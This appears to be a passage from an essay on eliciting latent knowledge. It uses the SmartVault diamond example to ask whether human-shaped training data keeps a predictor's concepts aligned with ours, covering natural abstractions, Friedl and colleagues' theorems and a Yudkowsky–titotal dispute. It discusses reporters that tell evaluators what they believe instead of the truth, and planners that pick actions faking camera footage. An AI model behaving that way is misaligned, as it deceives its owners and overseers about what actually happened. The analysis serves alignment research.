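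Footage full of people may help the human simulator in another way. A predictor has to model people to predict what they do on camera, and a reporter trained on top of it could reuse that model instead of learning its own. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a reporter could learn to imitate people even if the predictor had no model of them.

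They also consider shaping the data on purpose. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. A human operator secretly uses flaw 9 to fake the video, then labels the clip truthfully. Observers check flaws 12, 17 and 90, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates these observers gets the clip wrong, so training penalizes it. A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets the clip right but would still miss tampering that depends on physics no person understands. The operator has put a human concept of tampering into the data as directly as anyone could, but the reporter can learn that concept without learning to report what the predictor knows.

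### Would the diamond stand out anyway?

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, hopes to find human concepts in a predictor without relying on human labels. The idea is to look for information that is relevant to many different parts of the footage. Suppose the brightness of a patch of wall in frame *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *L* + *E*ᵢ

where *L* is the room's lighting, with a variance of 4, and *E*ᵢ is noise, with a variance of 1, that is independent in every frame. Any two frames then have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Once you know *L*, only the noise is left, and the correlation is zero. In general, Wentworth looks for a summary *F*(*X*) of all the frames that makes most of them approximately independent of one another. The lighting would be part of this summary, and so would the diamond's shape, because one clear view of it helps to predict hundreds of other frames.

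This gives a possible way to detect the thief's screen. Suppose the real diamond has a tiny flaw that shows in the early frames. If the diamond on the screen lacks the flaw, the early frames no longer help predict that part of the later ones, which suggests that two different things have appeared in the same place. A perfect copy would defeat the test. The predictor may also never learn what is behind the screen, since it can predict the video without doing so. Wentworth answers that it may still have learned how diamonds move and stay put, and that people could use those rules to work out what happened off camera. The mathematics was unfinished when Wentworth described this. The summary would mix together information about the wall, the lighting and the diamond, which a reporter would need separated.

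*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims, and the origin of the data matters to them in different ways:

- Far less information than a full description is enough to predict a physical system's effects at a distance. This is a claim about the world, so it doesn't matter who holds the camera.
- People use these short summaries in everyday thought and language. This is a claim about people, and a predictor's training data can't change it.
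- Many kinds of learner will find the same summaries. Here the data do matter, because a learner can only summarise what it has received.

The summary *F*(*X*) would include traces of the camera alongside the diamond. A speck of dirt on the lens and the grid that compression leaves are in every frame, so both help make the frames predictable from one another.

If learners converge, the objection is right that mismatch is unlikely, but human choices have little to do with why.

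### Many translations fit the same answers

A reporter that never simulates people and always translates the predictor's own variables into answers could still give false answers. Training checks only whether its answers match the trainer's, and many different ways of translating the variables can produce that match.

Logicians have a precise version of this worry. A set of sentences has a model if some assignment of its words to objects makes every sentence true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has a model, so someone who is free to choose what the words refer to can always make consistent sentences true. A reporter has similar freedom in how it matches words to the predictor's variables. If the real diamond always throws a glint on the back wall, the reporter could use the variable for the glint as its meaning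 of "diamond". It would answer correctly in training but incorrectly if a thief took the diamond and left a torch that made the same glint.

It is possible to count the options in a small case. Suppose the predictor's state consists of *k* yes-or-no variables, which makes 2^*k* possible states, and the reporter has to assign "diamond present" or "diamond absent" to each. If the training scenes cover *m* of those states, the answers for the rest are free, so

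number of dictionaries that fit = 2^(2^*k* − *m*)

With three variables and training scenes that cover five of the eight states, eight dictionaries fit perfectly. Each scene in a new state halves the number of dictionaries that fit. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 states, so a thousand scenes, all in different states, still leave 2^1,047,576 dictionaries.

Developers would therefore need a way to choose among the dictionaries, such as preferring shorter ones. The objection helps most here, because if footage shaped by human choices has given the predictor a variable that closely tracks diamonds, "diamond" has a very short entry in the right dictionary. But glints may also have a short entry, and so may "what the owners will believe", particularly if the footage is full of people.

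Christiano and colleagues see the same danger for researchers who inspect a network's internals by hand. When a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's variables, a flexible tool can "make up" the structure researchers are looking for. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the right translation between the predictor's model and the human's should go through reality, since both models predict well because they correspond to the same world, but the researchers have no precise way to specify this.

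Dictionaries that agree on all the training footage can differ enormously elsewhere. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk. An AI that cares about keeping "humans" around might replace us with something that uses fewer resources and fits its concept of a human but not ours. The two concepts might pick out exactly the same things in ordinary footage. Human selection of the footage doesn't prevent this kind of disagreement, because the disagreement is about things nobody has filmed.

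### A shared ontology is not enough

If the objection succeeds completely, the predictor has exactly the variables that people have. Friedl and colleagues prove their results under this assumption. They represent the environment as a network of named variables, some of which developers can observe and some of which are latent, meaning developers can only infer them. An agent counts as robustly capable if it does as well as possible on the training objective however the environment changes. Nobody can check a latent variable directly, so training can reward answers about it only according to what an evaluator believes.

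Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can only judge answers about it from the same reports. In another example, a drone sends its operator a camera feed and laser distance measurements. The operator receives everything the drone does but can't make sense of the laser data, so the drone may know much more about the shapes around it. The operator and the drone share the same variables and observations, but the drone still has knowledge that the operator lacks.

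Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will say what the evaluator believes instead of what it believes itself.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that says what the evaluator believes. This holds for any training method that has no preference among robustly capable agents.

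The second result shows that the objection's conclusion isn't enough to protect the SmartVault's owners. It doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't cover a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, such as simplicity.

The origin of the data matters to these theorems because it affects which situations training covers. Friedl and colleagues imagine an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. If the developers use only code that the engineer can judge reliably, all the labels will be right. But an agent that detects faults and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict will then give identical answers on that code, and will differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Careful human selection therefore prevents the mistakes in the first result but leaves the ambiguity in the second.

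Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch would also make it unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that the system's model doesn't contain.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Some thought experiments make much larger claims about what a machine could learn from raw observations. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the stars start to flicker in a pattern that people on Earth receive at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits received form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each. A second grid arrives ten years later, then a third. The people in the story, who are on average much cleverer than we are, work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space and infer its physics from a handful of frames. Much later, creatures in the pictures begin moving objects with their tentacles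 and making signs to teach the humans to say "rock".

The senders in this story thoroughly shape the data by choosing the grid, the 32-bit cells, the view and eventually the lesson. The humans learn a lot about the senders from these choices, including how they probably evolved and how to manipulate them, but don't come to think like the senders. The story is fiction, so it can't show what a real learner would do, but it coherently depicts someone who understands another mind's concepts and keeps a different ontology.

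Yudkowsky concludes that people vastly underestimate how much one can learn from sensory data. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity "as a hypothesis", though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple.

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that this is wrong or at least misleading. The machine could learn some things quickly. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle move farther than marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that the apple is speeding up. Gravity as an attraction between masses is much harder, because two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

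*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds it would move

½*at*² = ½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres

or just over a nanometre. The figures in titotal's post are smaller, with an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹² and a movement of about a tenth of a nanometre, apparently because titotal did not divide the force by the apple's mass. Left alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours instead of the five days titotal gives.

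The correction does not change the conclusion. If a webcam's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers one metre, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, and the movement in ten seconds is roughly a 400,000th of a pixel. Three frames at 30 frames per second span a fifteenth of a second. In that time, an apple dropped from rest falls 2.2 centimetres, or about 42 pixels, while the other apple pulls it sideways by about a ten-billionth of a pixel, far less than a light breeze would move it.

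To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lies out of view. Simpler explanations would fit as well, such as a camera in an accelerating spaceship. The pictures could also be computer-generated, as titotal's two examples were, with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's theory.

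Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less about information than it seems. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *That Alien Message* that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and titotal's calculation shows that the gravitational pull between two apples has practically no correlation with a webcam's pixels. Part of the dispute is about the word "hypothesis". A machine that lists every short set of equations might have general relativity on its list before it receives any frames, but titotal takes the claim to be that the frames would make the theory reasonably likely, and is right to reject that claim.

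titotal concludes that observations have to be "fit for purpose". Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses with a delicate balance, very heavy balls and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and nobody would assemble such a thing by accident. People who choose a webcam therefore put a limit on what any predictor can learn from it, however intelligent it is. This makes it less likely that a predictor trained on ordinary video would think in terms of some deep physics that we haven't discovered. Christiano and colleagues already considered that kind of mismatch unlikely. The messy kind needs no hidden physics, since a predictor could develop it from glints, shadows and moving people, all of which a webcam records perfectly well.

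### What the objection does damage

The objection works better against some of the evidence people use to judge whether mismatch is likely. Researchers can't examine a predictor trained on an unselected record of the world, so they examine networks trained on pictures and videos that people made. The results may not carry over.

Suppose someone gives even odds that the world alone would teach a network a human-like concept of a tree. If it would, they expect to find the concept in a trained network 90% of the time. If it wouldn't, they expect to find it 10% of the time. Finding it should then raise their confidence from 50% to

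0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose the network learned from photographs, and photographers' habits could have supplied the concept even if the world alone would not. The 10% then becomes 60%, and the same discovery raises confidence only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would change the result in the same direction.

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* counts simple representations of trees in neural networks as evidence that "tree" is a natural abstraction. That evidence is weaker if the networks learned from pictures people took because they wanted to show a tree. This objection supports what optimists about natural abstractions conclude about systems trained on human footage, but it weakens one of their reasons for believing that every learner will converge on our concepts.

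Pessimists have a similar problem. A network that sorts photographs by their compression settings looks alien, but people designed the compression. Unprocessed readings from a different kind of sensor might contain no such traces of human design, so the network isn't good evidence about how alien the ontology of a predictor given those readings would be.

The damage is limited, because developers will probably keep training predictors on footage that people recorded and filtered. Existing networks remain good evidence about those predictors, at least on scenes like those in their training data. The SmartVault would soon go beyond such scenes, because its planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good, and people don't choose which unusual situations it considers. If one plan in a million would fake the video perfectly, developers who tested 10,000 random plans would have about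 a 1% chance of finding one. A planner that searched 100 million would find about a hundred, and its search criterion would not rule out any of them.
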